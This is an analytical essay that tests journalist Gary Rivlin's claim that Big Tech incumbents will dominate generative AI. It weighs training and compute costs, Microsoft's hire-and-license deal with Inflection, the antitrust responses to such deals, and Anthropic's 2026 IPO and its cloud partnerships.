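# Gary Rivlin on Big Tech's Dominance of the Generative AI Race

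## What does Gary Rivlin argue, and why would costs favor Big Tech?

Gary Rivlin is an American investigative journalist who has covered the technology industry since the mid-1990s for *Wired*, *The New York Times* and other publications. His book *AI Valley*, published in March 2025, follows the commercial scramble that began on November 30, 2022, when the startup OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free. Rivlin concluded that the incumbents, the companies already dominant before that day, would probably dominate artificial intelligence as well. They are chiefly Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, count as newcomers, even though they have since grown large. Rivlin's main reason is that building and running a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, costs more than a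 young company can easily raise.

### How he changed his mind

In 2022, before he turned to AI and the incumbents, Rivlin had a proposal for a book on the investor Marc Andreessen, as he recounts in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 812 transcript* (2025). Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, he got a batch email from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, about a new company, Inflection. Hoffman became the book's main character. His range of roles made him a good subject for a reporter: he had been an early funder of OpenAI, sat on Microsoft's board, worked as an investor and now had a startup of his own.

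Rivlin did his reporting from the start of 2023 to the end of 2024. He spent more than a year of that time in the San Francisco Bay Area shadowing founders and investors, according to KQED's *Artificial Intelligence's Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin*. He originally planned to follow three startups (Inflection, the video-generation company Runway and an underdog) to find out which young company would be the next Google or Facebook, according to Sandbox Labs AI's *AI Valley* (2025), an account of a talk he gave that April. By the time he finished, he said on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533*, he had realized that "the next Google was probably going to be Google", and the next Facebook would be Meta.

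Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, but its chief executive and most of its staff still left for Microsoft in 2024. Three companies are a small sample, though, and the one at the center of the book is one that gave up. Whether Rivlin is right depends much more on the economics he describes than on the startups he chose.

### Where the money goes

The first expense is training, in which a company builds a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, often for months. The industry calls this computer time "compute". A startup can rent compute from a cloud provider instead of buying the machines, as a generation of web companies did to keep their costs down, but using thousands of chips nonstop for months is still very expensive.

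Rivlin has given two estimates of how fast the cost of training, fine-tuning and running generative AI models grew. On unSILOed Podcast in spring 2025, he said it rose from tens of millions of dollars, maybe hundreds of millions, at the start of 2023 to billions, if not tens of billions, by the end of 2024. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Pulitzer-Winning Journalist*, an interview from mid-2025, he said it rose from millions or tens of millions to hundreds of millions, if not billions.

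The second set of figures is roughly a tenth of the first at both ends. Both imply something like a hundredfold rise in two years, so Rivlin is consistent about the slope and loose about the level. For a single model the lower version looks closer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), an interview from that June, that a current model cost about $100 million and that some then in training were nearer $1 billion. The higher version makes more sense as the yearly budget of a whole company. In the April talk Rivlin said that OpenAI had taken in $3.5 billion in a year and lost $5 billion, which puts its spending at about $8.5 billion. (Sandbox Labs AI dates those figures to 2023. Rivlin elsewhere gives revenue of almost $4 billion for 2024, which is the likelier year.)

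A company trains each model once but pays for inference, the work of running the model, every time somebody uses it. One more visitor to a web page costs its owner almost nothing, whereas every chatbot answer requires more compute. Rivlin said in March 2025 on Fresh Air's *Karen Russell's 'The Antidote' is an American epic* (2025), a broadcast whose page is titled after the book review that followed his segment, that operating a model costs about as much as training it. He added that most people use chatbots for free, and that heavy usage costs the companies far more than the $20 a month that subscribers pay. One of the startups he followed, an AI search company, held back new features because the compute might have bankrupted it. He told TWiT that it even stopped some of its marketing because it was bringing in too many users, although growth is supposed to attract a startup's next investor.

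Hiring adds to the costs. Rivlin (2026), in *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, an adapted excerpt from the book, describes the old Silicon Valley bargain, in which employees accepted modest salaries in exchange for shares that might be worth a fortune. AI engineers still wanted the shares, but they also wanted signing bonuses and salaries that could exceed $1 million a year. Google and Facebook had been bidding for the same few researchers since the early 2010s, so pay was already high before most of the startups existed.

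Rivlin's argument about data is less convincing, at least for the first generation of chatbots. He argues that companies like Google, Facebook or Microsoft could amass more data than any company started in a dorm room, and in the Info-Tech interview he says that OpenAI asked to buy access to Google's data and Google refused. Google's data may well make its models better or cheaper to train, as Rivlin says, but OpenAI had already built ChatGPT without it, largely from text on the open internet.

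Rivlin also counts reach as an advantage, meaning the ability to put a chatbot in front of people who already use a company's other products. Apple has about a billion iPhones in use, and Meta's apps have billions of users. His evidence for the value of reach is mixed. Google's chatbot, Gemini, became one of the two or three most popular despite a run of embarrassing launches, which he attributes to Google being the front door to the internet. Meta's assistant was also available to billions, but he told TWiT that only a fraction of them used it, while about 300 million people went out of their way to visit ChatGPT.

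All of this favors companies that can lose money for a long time. On Fresh Air, Rivlin called the contest "almost like a race of attrition". Companies kept overtaking one another, the leading chatbots became largely interchangeable, and nobody could see how any of them would turn a profit. Google, which he estimated had about $100 billion in reserves, could absorb losses for five years or more. A startup that is losing money has to raise more from investors every year or so, and one bad year for fundraising may put it out of business even if its product is excellent.

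Amodei has described the same danger at Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. It takes one to two years to build or reserve a data center, so a company has to commit to compute long before it knows what it will earn. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei said nothing could stop Anthropic from going bankrupt if it bought compute on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the same reasoning applies to smaller amounts. An incumbent that overestimates demand for its chatbot can cover the loss with advertising or cloud profits, which Anthropic does not have.

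### The $100 billion forecast

Rivlin told TWiT that Amodei was predicting that training one of these models would cost $100 billion by 2027. He compared this with the $150 billion to $160 billion that venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in young companies in return for shares, had put into AI startups in 2023 and 2024 combined.

If these figures are taken at face value, one training run would use between 62 and 67 percent of that two-year total, or about 15 to 16 months of all venture funding for AI. Rivlin adds that a large venture fund has about $1 billion. A hundred large funds would therefore have to put all their money into the same company to pay for one model. No fund invests like that, because funds are meant to spread their money across many companies. If each put in a tenth of its money, which would still be a big commitment, the company would need a thousand of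 them.

A $100 billion training run would also use up the entire cash reserve that Rivlin credits to Google. But Google's other businesses would immediately start to replenish it, so the advantage lies much more in their profits than in the cash.

Rivlin's version resembles a blend of two things Amodei said in 2024. In a June interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, Amodei was indeed talking about the cost of a model. He said that if spending rose to "10 or a hundred billion", which he expected in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027", models might well become better than most people at most things. The $100 billion figure is the top of that range. In November, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said frontier companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion. He expected them to reach a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and said that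 by 2027 there would probably be ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters".

A cluster is a data center's worth of linked chips, and a training run is one job done on them. The trade publication DCD reported the November remark as a forecast of $100 billion data centers, which is the natural reading. Rivlin has the speaker, the year and the number right, but he either applied the number to a training run instead of a cluster or took the upper end of the June range and left out the rest. *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his own written summary of the book, is hardly better. It attributes to unnamed "experts" the prediction that a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027.

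Training a model can cost far less than building the cluster it runs on. Suppose a $100 billion cluster stays useful for four years and training one model occupies all of it for three months. The run then uses one sixteenth of the cluster's life, or $6.25 billion, before electricity and staff. That is 4 percent of the two-year venture total, while the whole cluster would be nearly two-thirds. It is also much less than the $40 billion that one successful startup, OpenAI, raised in a single round in 2025, which Rivlin calls the largest in the history of venture capital.

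Some of his argument survives the correction. He told Info-Tech that even a bill of $3 billion, $5 billion or $10 billion is beyond a $1 billion fund, which is true. When the TWiT hosts, with the cheap models of the Chinese startup DeepSeek in mind, asked whether models had to be so big, he conceded that the price might not reach $100 billion. Somebody still has to build the cluster, though. A startup that rents its compute pays for three months instead of four years, but it usually rents from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and Rivlin points out that all three have earned well from hosting other companies' models. The smaller figure supports the claim that very few startups could pay for a frontier model, not that none ever could, and those few would have to raise money on a scale that ordinary venture funds were never designed for.

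### Why a startup moved first

Rivlin acknowledges that money doesn't decide everything, since Google had plenty of it and still didn't release the first famous chatbot. Google researchers published the Transformer paper, which introduced the design ChatGPT depends on, in 2017. By around 2020 the company had a comparable chatbot, called Meena, but would not release it. The public heard about a later one, LaMDA, in June 2022, mainly because Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that it was sentient. Google called the claim unfounded and eventually fired him.

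Rivlin blames Big Tech's delay in releasing chatbots on Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users quickly taught it to repeat abuse, and within 24 hours it was denying the Holocaust and Microsoft had shut it down. He says that executives and publicists at every large technology company remembered the episode, and that a company with something like $100 billion in revenue had far more to lose from a repeat than OpenAI did. Google also had to consult layers of managers before deciding, which OpenAI did not. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then working at Google, grew so frustrated with the delay that he quit and started Inflection with Hoffman.

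Rivlin bases this interpretation on conversations with people at the companies, and it is unlikely to be the whole story. A chatbot that answers questions directly also threatened the search advertising that pays for nearly everything else at Google. The explanation covers who went first but leaves open who can afford to stay. It does show that the size Rivlin treats as an advantage also has a drawback, because the company is afraid of damaging the same established business that funds years of losses. That fear probably weakened once ChatGPT had shown that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Google kept stumbling after it entered the market, and at one point its AI recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, but the company could afford to keep trying.

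### The internet boom

Rivlin covered the internet boom of the 1990s as a reporter, and he thinks the mood was similar then. Promises were overheated, investors funded vague ideas, and established companies feared losing what they had. In 1995, though, newcomers did break through. In *AI*, an essay on how much of each technological wave went to startups, the technology investor Elad Gil thinks that most of the value of the first internet wave went to new companies, including Google, Amazon, eBay and Netflix. Microsoft, Apple, IBM and a few other incumbents got a smaller share by extending what they already sold.

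American venture capital totaled less than $10 billion in 1995, Rivlin told Info-Tech, compared with more than $300 billion in 2021. An internet startup then did not need a billion dollars to find out whether anybody wanted its product, so thousands could try. Rivlin is surely right that this is no longer true at the frontier of AI.

Yet the incumbents of the 1990s also had plenty of money. Microsoft was the most feared company in technology when Rivlin published a book about it in 1999, but by his account it then grew richer and less relevant until 2014. Gil still expected startups to do well in the current wave of AI, though he notes that the previous one, before chatbots, went almost entirely to incumbents despite a lot of startup activity.

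## What happened to Inflection, and how do hire-and-license deals work?

Inflection had nearly everything a startup could want except the income of an established company. Suleyman and Hoffman founded it in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a leading AI researcher. Suleyman became chief executive and Simonyan chief scientist, while Hoffman sat on the board. Much of what the public knows about the company comes from *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom.

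### Pi and the next $2 billion

Suleyman first planned an AI "chief of staff" that would manage a person's work and private life, according to Robison's (2024) Fortune report, *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*. In May 2023, Inflection released a more modest product called Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion, with emotional intelligence as its selling point.

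Rivlin (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*, describes how a "personality team" of engineers, two linguists and a former advertising director shaped Pi's personality. They listed traits they wanted, such as kindness, and traits they didn't, such as arrogance. People then gave Pi's answers numerical scores, an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the team repeated the process. Some other developers used this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, mainly to stop a model from producing offensive material.

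In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, and its investors included Bill Gates, according to Fortune's *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024). That brought its total funding to about $1.5 billion. Yet by the fall of 2023 Hoffman and Suleyman were already discussing the company's uncertain future, even though Pi had millions of monthly users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

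In early 2024 Inflection's founders concluded that they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months, a third more than the company had raised since it was founded. Rivlin writes that they might have needed $4 billion or $6 billion after that. He quotes a founder who had given up on his startup and expected no consumer AI startup to "make it" in the next five to ten years. Rivlin doesn't name the founder in his summary of the book, but the description fits Suleyman. The forecast may be biased, since a founder who has just left his company has some reason to believe that nobody else could have saved it. It is also too early to judge, because the period it covers ends between 2029 and 2034.

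### What Microsoft paid for

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them, but Microsoft did not buy the company.

The CMA lists the terms of the deal but blacks out the sums. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive license to its intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others. Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and placed fewer restrictions on how the company could spend it. Microsoft also agreed to lend some of the former employees back to Inflection for engineering support during a transition period.

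The news site The Information reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that most of the money was for a license to sell Inflection's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, puts the license at $620 million and the waiver of legal claims at $30 million.

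Investors received $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, and kept their shares, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. The $650 million can't have covered that, because repaying $1.5 billion takes $1.65 billion even at the lower rate. Inflection needed another $1 billion. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* mentions cash on hand. The larger credit line may also have helped, and some investors may have contributed computing time instead of cash or settled for less. But if most of that $1 billion was unspent money, the founders gave up long before the company was broke. Rivlin's account allows for this, since he describes people who expected a bill they didn't think they could pay.

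In a second report, The Information called what remained of Inflection "a shell of its former self". Sean White took over as chief executive on the day of the announcement, and the company turned to building custom chatbots for businesses. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on messages.

A hire-and-license deal differs legally from a purchase in what the buyer acquires. The main American merger statute, the Clayton Act, covers acquisitions of a company's shares or assets. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report most large acquisitions before completing them, so that the authorities can object. The reporting threshold in 2026 was $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026). The $650 million in the Inflection deal is nearly five times that. But companies must report a deal only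 if the buyer acquires voting shares or assets, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Job offers and a non-exclusive license appear to be neither, and Microsoft could announce the deal after it had already hired the people.

Robison could not imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a challenge from regulators, who had opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI that January. Microsoft gave the CMA a different reason for not buying the company, though both may well be true. It said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" and that some showed additional motives, which the published decision withholds.

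Hoffman was on both sides of the deal, as a co-founder of Inflection and a director of Microsoft. Robison notes that in an ordinary acquisition, Hoffman would no doubt have had to withdraw from Microsoft's deliberations. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn afterward that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome". Few founders have a connection like his to a company with $650 million to spend, so Inflection's ending was probably not typical of startups that can't pay for compute.

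### Was cost the cause?

Rivlin thinks Inflection lost to companies with more money. The introduction to his article on Pi gives a simpler reason, that the chatbot "failed to gain market share", and CMA figures support this. In February 2024, ChatGPT received 60 to 70 percent of British web visits to 14 leading chatbots, Google's Gemini received 10 to 20 percent, and Pi received less than 5 percent. Pi ranked tenth, well behind the ninth, and its share stayed flat through April, while Anthropic's Claude rose from below 5 percent to between 5 and 10 percent.

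These figures leave out visits through apps. Microsoft chose the 14 chatbots, and it had an interest in making Pi look unimportant. But the CMA also asked rival developers, and several did not know Inflection well enough to have an opinion of it.

Pi's underlying model performed about as well as many competitors on common tests, and Microsoft told the CMA that it cost less to train and run than some of the leading models. So Inflection did not fail because it was unusually expensive. But Pi earned little or nothing, and Microsoft argued that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund the development of new models.

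A rough calculation supports Microsoft on this point. At the usual $20 a month, Inflection would have needed about 8.3 million subscribers for a full year to raise $2 billion, before the cost of serving them. Pi had millions of users, so nearly all of them would have had to pay. If Inflection had needed only $200 million, about 830,000 subscribers would have been enough, which Pi might conceivably have reached.

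Cost and weak demand are therefore hard to separate. Rivlin is right that the high cost of models determined how popular Pi had to be, but Pi was nowhere near popular enough, and other startups with similar bills persuaded investors to keep covering them. His sources on why Inflection gave up also included its founders, for whom "too expensive" is a kinder explanation than "not enough people wanted it". One company isn't enough to tell which factor mattered more. A startup that had the users and still couldn't afford the models would be a better test.

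### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, comes close. In February 2024 it had 5 to 10 percent of the British visits that the CMA counted, more than Claude or Pi. That August its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, where they had worked until 2021, and around 30 researchers went too. In October the company said it would stop building large language models.

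Lazzaro (2024), in *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*, reports that Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said the reason was that competing had become "insanely expensive" and frontier models were hard to finance even on a very large startup's budget. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023, a tenth of Inflection's total. Its case is better evidence for Rivlin than Inflection's because it already had an audience. But Perella spoke two months after the founders had left, when Character.AI was short of expertise as well as money.

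The company gave up the expensive work of building its own models. It said it would use models that others had built and concentrate on the chatbots that had attracted users, whereas Inflection turned to business customers.

### The deals of 2025

Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept in June 2024, hiring its founders and about two-thirds of its employees. Deals involving larger companies followed. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework*, describes the Scale AI and Groq deals below, and the news site PYMNTS adds details of the Groq license. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) mention the Windsurf deal in a letter to the American authorities.

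| Buyer | Startup | Sum | What the buyer obtained | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scale AI, which prepares training data | $14.3 billion | A 49 percent stake instead of a license | Founder Alexandr Wang |
| Google | Windsurf, which makes coding tools | Not announced | A license to Windsurf's technology | Both co-founders and part of the research team |
| Nvidia | Groq, which designs chips for inference | Not announced | A non-exclusive license to chip technology | Founder Jonathan Ross, other leaders and engineers |

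Meta's deal is a borderline case because Meta bought shares, at a price that valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, bought access to a rival's design. None of the three startups was trying to sell a consumer chatbot. The deals show that buyers like the structure, but they offer little support for Rivlin's claim that the cost of frontier models pushes startups into deals with incumbents.

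### What the merger authorities did

The CMA had to decide whether the deal was a merger. Under British law, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities rather than a legal company. The CMA reasoned that AI products quickly go out of date without continued development, so the development team is the core of the business. A team with the relevant know-how might therefore count as an enterprise even if the buyer took nothing else. Microsoft had hired the team and obtained a license, and the team kept working on Inflection's plans for consumer products after the move.

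The CMA also needed Microsoft and Inflection to have a combined share of at least a quarter of some British market. Copilot and Pi together had less than 10 percent of chatbot visits. The CMA therefore counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's too, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI, which raised the combined share to 60 to 70 percent. Another buyer might not have met this test.

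After establishing that it could act, the CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi was too small to restrain Microsoft and was not growing, and competitors could readily copy the features it was developing. The decision gives the CMA a way to look at similar deals in future, but it weakens the claim that Inflection was a serious rival that Microsoft removed.

In the European Union, many of these deals fall below the thresholds for compulsory review. The law firm Torys reports that the European Commission encourages member states to refer the deals to it anyway.

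American authorities have talked more than they have acted. News broke in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Microsoft's dealings with Inflection, and by that October it was also looking into Amazon's deal with Adept. In January 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that the agency was examining whether companies used such deals to get around merger review, and that it might issue new guidance. The following month, the law firm Mintz noted in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) that there had been little guidance or litigation so far. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

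If the FTC can prove that, it can use an existing rule, 801.90, under which the authorities ignore a structure chosen to avoid reporting and look at the substance of the deal. They used it in the late 1980s against arrangements in which a buyer brought in an investment bank to avoid filing, as HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains. Senators have suggested that Nvidia's deal with Groq may have broken the rule.

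Proving that a deal should have been reported is easier than proving that it harmed competition. In September 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General was still using older merger cases to work out how a court might assess that harm. In one of them, United States v. General Dynamics, a coal producer's past sales made it look stronger than it was, because it had already used up or committed most of its reserves. The Supreme Court looked at its future ability to compete instead. An AI startup's sales may understate its strength, since a company that sells almost nothing today might have the people and research to become a strong competitor. The CMA looked for that potential in Inflection and didn't find it. Groq may be a harder case, and the association says that public reporting alone can't establish how its deal affected competition.

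### Did Microsoft remove a rival or rescue a startup?

The law professors Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley think the authorities are right to worry. In *Coopting Disruption* (2024), they ask why no company in the past 20 years has commercialized a new technology in a way that threatens the technology giants. They argue that the giants have learned to co-opt startups. The giants find startups with threatening technology, influence them with money and access to data or other resources, and lobby for regulation that makes it harder for startups to compete. If a startup becomes a threat anyway, the giants buy it and put its people to work on their own projects.

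In their 2024 New York Times article *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, Lemley and Wansley give Inflection as an example and describe Microsoft as "gutting" it. The loss matters, they write, because an established company risks losing sales of its old products if it releases a new one, as Google did with search advertising, and it rewards managers for small improvements that please existing customers. Engineers also have more to gain from shares in a startup that might grow enormously.

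Some of this fits Inflection well. Microsoft had invested in the company and lent it money before hiring its staff, and it did redirect them to its own products. The idea that Microsoft was disposing of a threat fits badly, because the CMA found that few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection, even though Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors.

The usual defence of these deals is that they return money to investors, who can then back new startups, and that people would fund fewer risky companies if the law blocked them. This has some merit, since Inflection's investors might otherwise have lost a great deal. But $1.10 on the dollar is a poor return in venture capital, where a few big successes have to pay for many failures. A fund that put equal sums into ten startups, lost everything on five and got $1.10 on the dollar from the rest would end up with 55 percent of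 its money. The prospect of such a deal reduces what investors expect to lose in a failure, but it is unlikely to be why anyone invests. It may also encourage founders to assemble a team that an incumbent would like to hire, instead of building a company that could compete with one.

Rivlin and the two professors agree that incumbents end up with the talent, but they would expect different outcomes if a regulator blocked a deal like Microsoft's. Rivlin's account suggests that Inflection would have sought $2 billion it probably couldn't raise, while the professors' account suggests that a competitor might have survived. Nobody gave the CMA evidence that Inflection would have collapsed without Microsoft, so it compared the deal with Inflection continuing as before. Even then, the CMA expected Pi to make little difference to competition.

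## OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field: does that refute him?

Rivlin's conclusion that incumbents will dominate AI can mean that they will build the best models, buy the startups that do, or collect much of the money whoever builds the models. He said something close to each of these in 2025, sometimes within a few minutes of each other, and some of these claims have held up much better than others since.

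### Who builds the best models

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The newcomers' lead is not secure, since three weeks earlier another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on the same index while only selected users could try it.

The other incumbents are further back. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay by a philosopher and a law professor in the *Minnesota Law Review*, places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier in early 2026, with Elon Musk's xAI as a possible fourth. It counts Meta among the companies whose models would have led the field six months earlier. The essay describes Microsoft as an investor, not a frontier developer, even though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two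 years before. Neither Amazon nor Apple is on the essay's list, though Amazon sells its own Nova models.

Rivlin's forecast that Google and Meta would lead has held up well for Google. Meta is harder to explain with an argument based on cost, because it has never been short of money and was not short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation worldwide, so others, including Google and Meta, had at least three-quarters of all AI compute.

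Cost does explain why there are so few leaders. In Digital Disruption's *This Is Why Big Tech Is Betting $300 Billion on AI*, the Info-Tech interview from mid-2025, Rivlin said that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised almost $100 billion between them. Very few startups will ever raise money on that scale. But these three entered the field despite the expense, and Meta didn't reach the front even though it could afford to spend as much.

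### Will a giant buy OpenAI or Anthropic?

In the same interview Rivlin said he feared it was "inevitable" that a giant such as Microsoft or Google would buy Anthropic or OpenAI, though a moment later he only wondered whether it was. He took Amodei's $100 billion forecast at face value and asked where Anthropic would find the money within two years. He supposed it could raise the sum but doubted it would be profitable by then. He wasn't sure OpenAI would survive either, even though it was worth $300 billion on paper, because it was still losing so much money. Rivlin told TWiT that Suleyman, near the end of *AI Valley*, also expects the giants to acquire the consumer chatbots.

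Anthropic raised the money by selling shares to the public. It filed on October 26, 2026, and went public on November 19 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put the offering at $81.3 billion, about four-fifths of the sum that had worried Rivlin. Private investors had valued the company at $380 billion that February, so its valuation roughly quadrupled in nine months.

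At that price, a buyer would need 15 times the cash reserve that Rivlin credits to Google, unless it paid mostly in its own shares. It would also need the agreement of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who control most shareholder votes through a single special share. Amazon and Google already own large stakes, but only in non-voting stock. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the two companies can more easily sell their stakes than use them to take control.

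OpenAI is also still independent, though Microsoft is a large shareholder. The two companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake they valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, which included Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has probably diluted that share. Goldstein and Salib describe the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as "as often conflictual as collaborative".

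Rivlin set no deadline, so a tech giant may still buy OpenAI or Anthropic. But the reason he gave for expecting this was wrong, because he underestimated how much other investors would put into a startup that was losing money. He was more accurate about companies such as Inflection and Character.AI, which had raised far less.

### Who takes the money

Rivlin also told TWiT in March 2025 that even if Anthropic won, the tech giants would own part of it. This is a more modest prediction than that of a takeover, and it has proved much more accurate.

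At the offering price, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 percent about $147 billion. Lichtenberg calculates that the two companies had invested roughly $51 billion, which leaves a paper gain of around $260 billion, more than three times what Anthropic's offering would raise. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares under certain conditions, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Microsoft, which already had a stake in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

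The incumbents also make money as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes this money whether or not it uses the compute. Spread evenly, the two promises come to about $27.5 billion a year. OpenAI similarly agreed in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

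*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, a report on the news site Semafor (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), found in the October filing that Anthropic also has $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. If Anthropic's growth disappointed its investors, it would still owe these sums, and the companies it owes would be natural candidates to rescue it. Rivlin's prediction of a takeover would then look much less dated.

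Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn money from sales of Claude. Many businesses buy it through an existing account with one of the three, which keeps a fee. These sales brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. This is the clearest support for Rivlin's point about reach. Consumers sought out ChatGPT, but companies often prefer to buy AI from a supplier they already use.

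Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its partners are also its competitors. They can see some of its prices and commercial terms, and they may give scarce compute to their own products or to other customers first. The second risk matters more when compute is short, and the shortage may well continue. In a May 2026 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

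Goldstein and Salib don't find the investments troubling. They write that capital has to come from somewhere and usually comes from earlier successes, and they point out that no incumbent owns or controls either startup outright. They are right about control, but an investor can collect much of the gains without it.

This defense of Rivlin has limits. Founders, employees and other investors own 72 percent of Anthropic. Amazon and Google have to spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity before they earn anything from renting out compute, so $231 billion in promised sales is worth far less than $231 billion in profit. Some of the money goes straight to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which were not among the few companies Rivlin was worried about. Anthropic names only Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners of this kind. Meta and Apple have no comparable claim on its success, so "the incumbents"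 here means only those with cloud businesses.

### DeepSeek and the fast followers

All three versions of Rivlin's argument assume that frontier models are extremely expensive, and DeepSeek gave people a reason to doubt that. In December 2024 it released its V3 model and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a weaker model released 21 months earlier.

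When the TWiT hosts raised this three months later, Rivlin said the reaction to DeepSeek was overstated. Inflection and others had already been using small models for simple questions to save compute, and DeepSeek had still needed a backer to provide millions of dollars. If engineers can do the same work for a tenth of the price, he said, they will build models ten times larger. He was referring to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because it became worthwhile to use them for more things. Cheaper training also doesn't reduce the cost of running the finished model for users.

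The point about funding is weak, since many startups can raise $5 million. The other two points are better, but testing them requires figures from 2026.

Goldstein and Salib make the most developed case that low costs will keep the market open. They are responding to legal scholars who think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railroads are the usual example, because track is very expensive to lay, one more passenger costs almost nothing to carry, and a second line beside the first would be wasteful. Training a model is like laying track, and answering one more question is like carrying one more passenger.

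Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor willing to wait can catch up for much less. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months as researchers find better training methods. A model's abilities also improve slowly as its developer adds compute, so a company that spends far less ends up only somewhat behind. Goldstein and Salib conclude that matching the best model six months later is cheap, and that a leader can charge high prices only briefly.

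Goldstein and Salib's own estimate supports a weaker conclusion. If costs halve every eight months, waiting six months reduces them by about 40 percent. That helps, but a company that couldn't raise $1 billion probably can't raise $600 million either. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the same rate would have cut a cost of $100 million to about $16 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5 million is much lower, partly because it covers only the training run, not the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib concede this, but reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research and that others can now copy the method without repeating that work.

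OpenAI and Anthropic are more persuasive counterexamples to Rivlin's claim that incumbents benefit from having so much data. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and good simulated environments, and records of what billions of people searched for are not much help.

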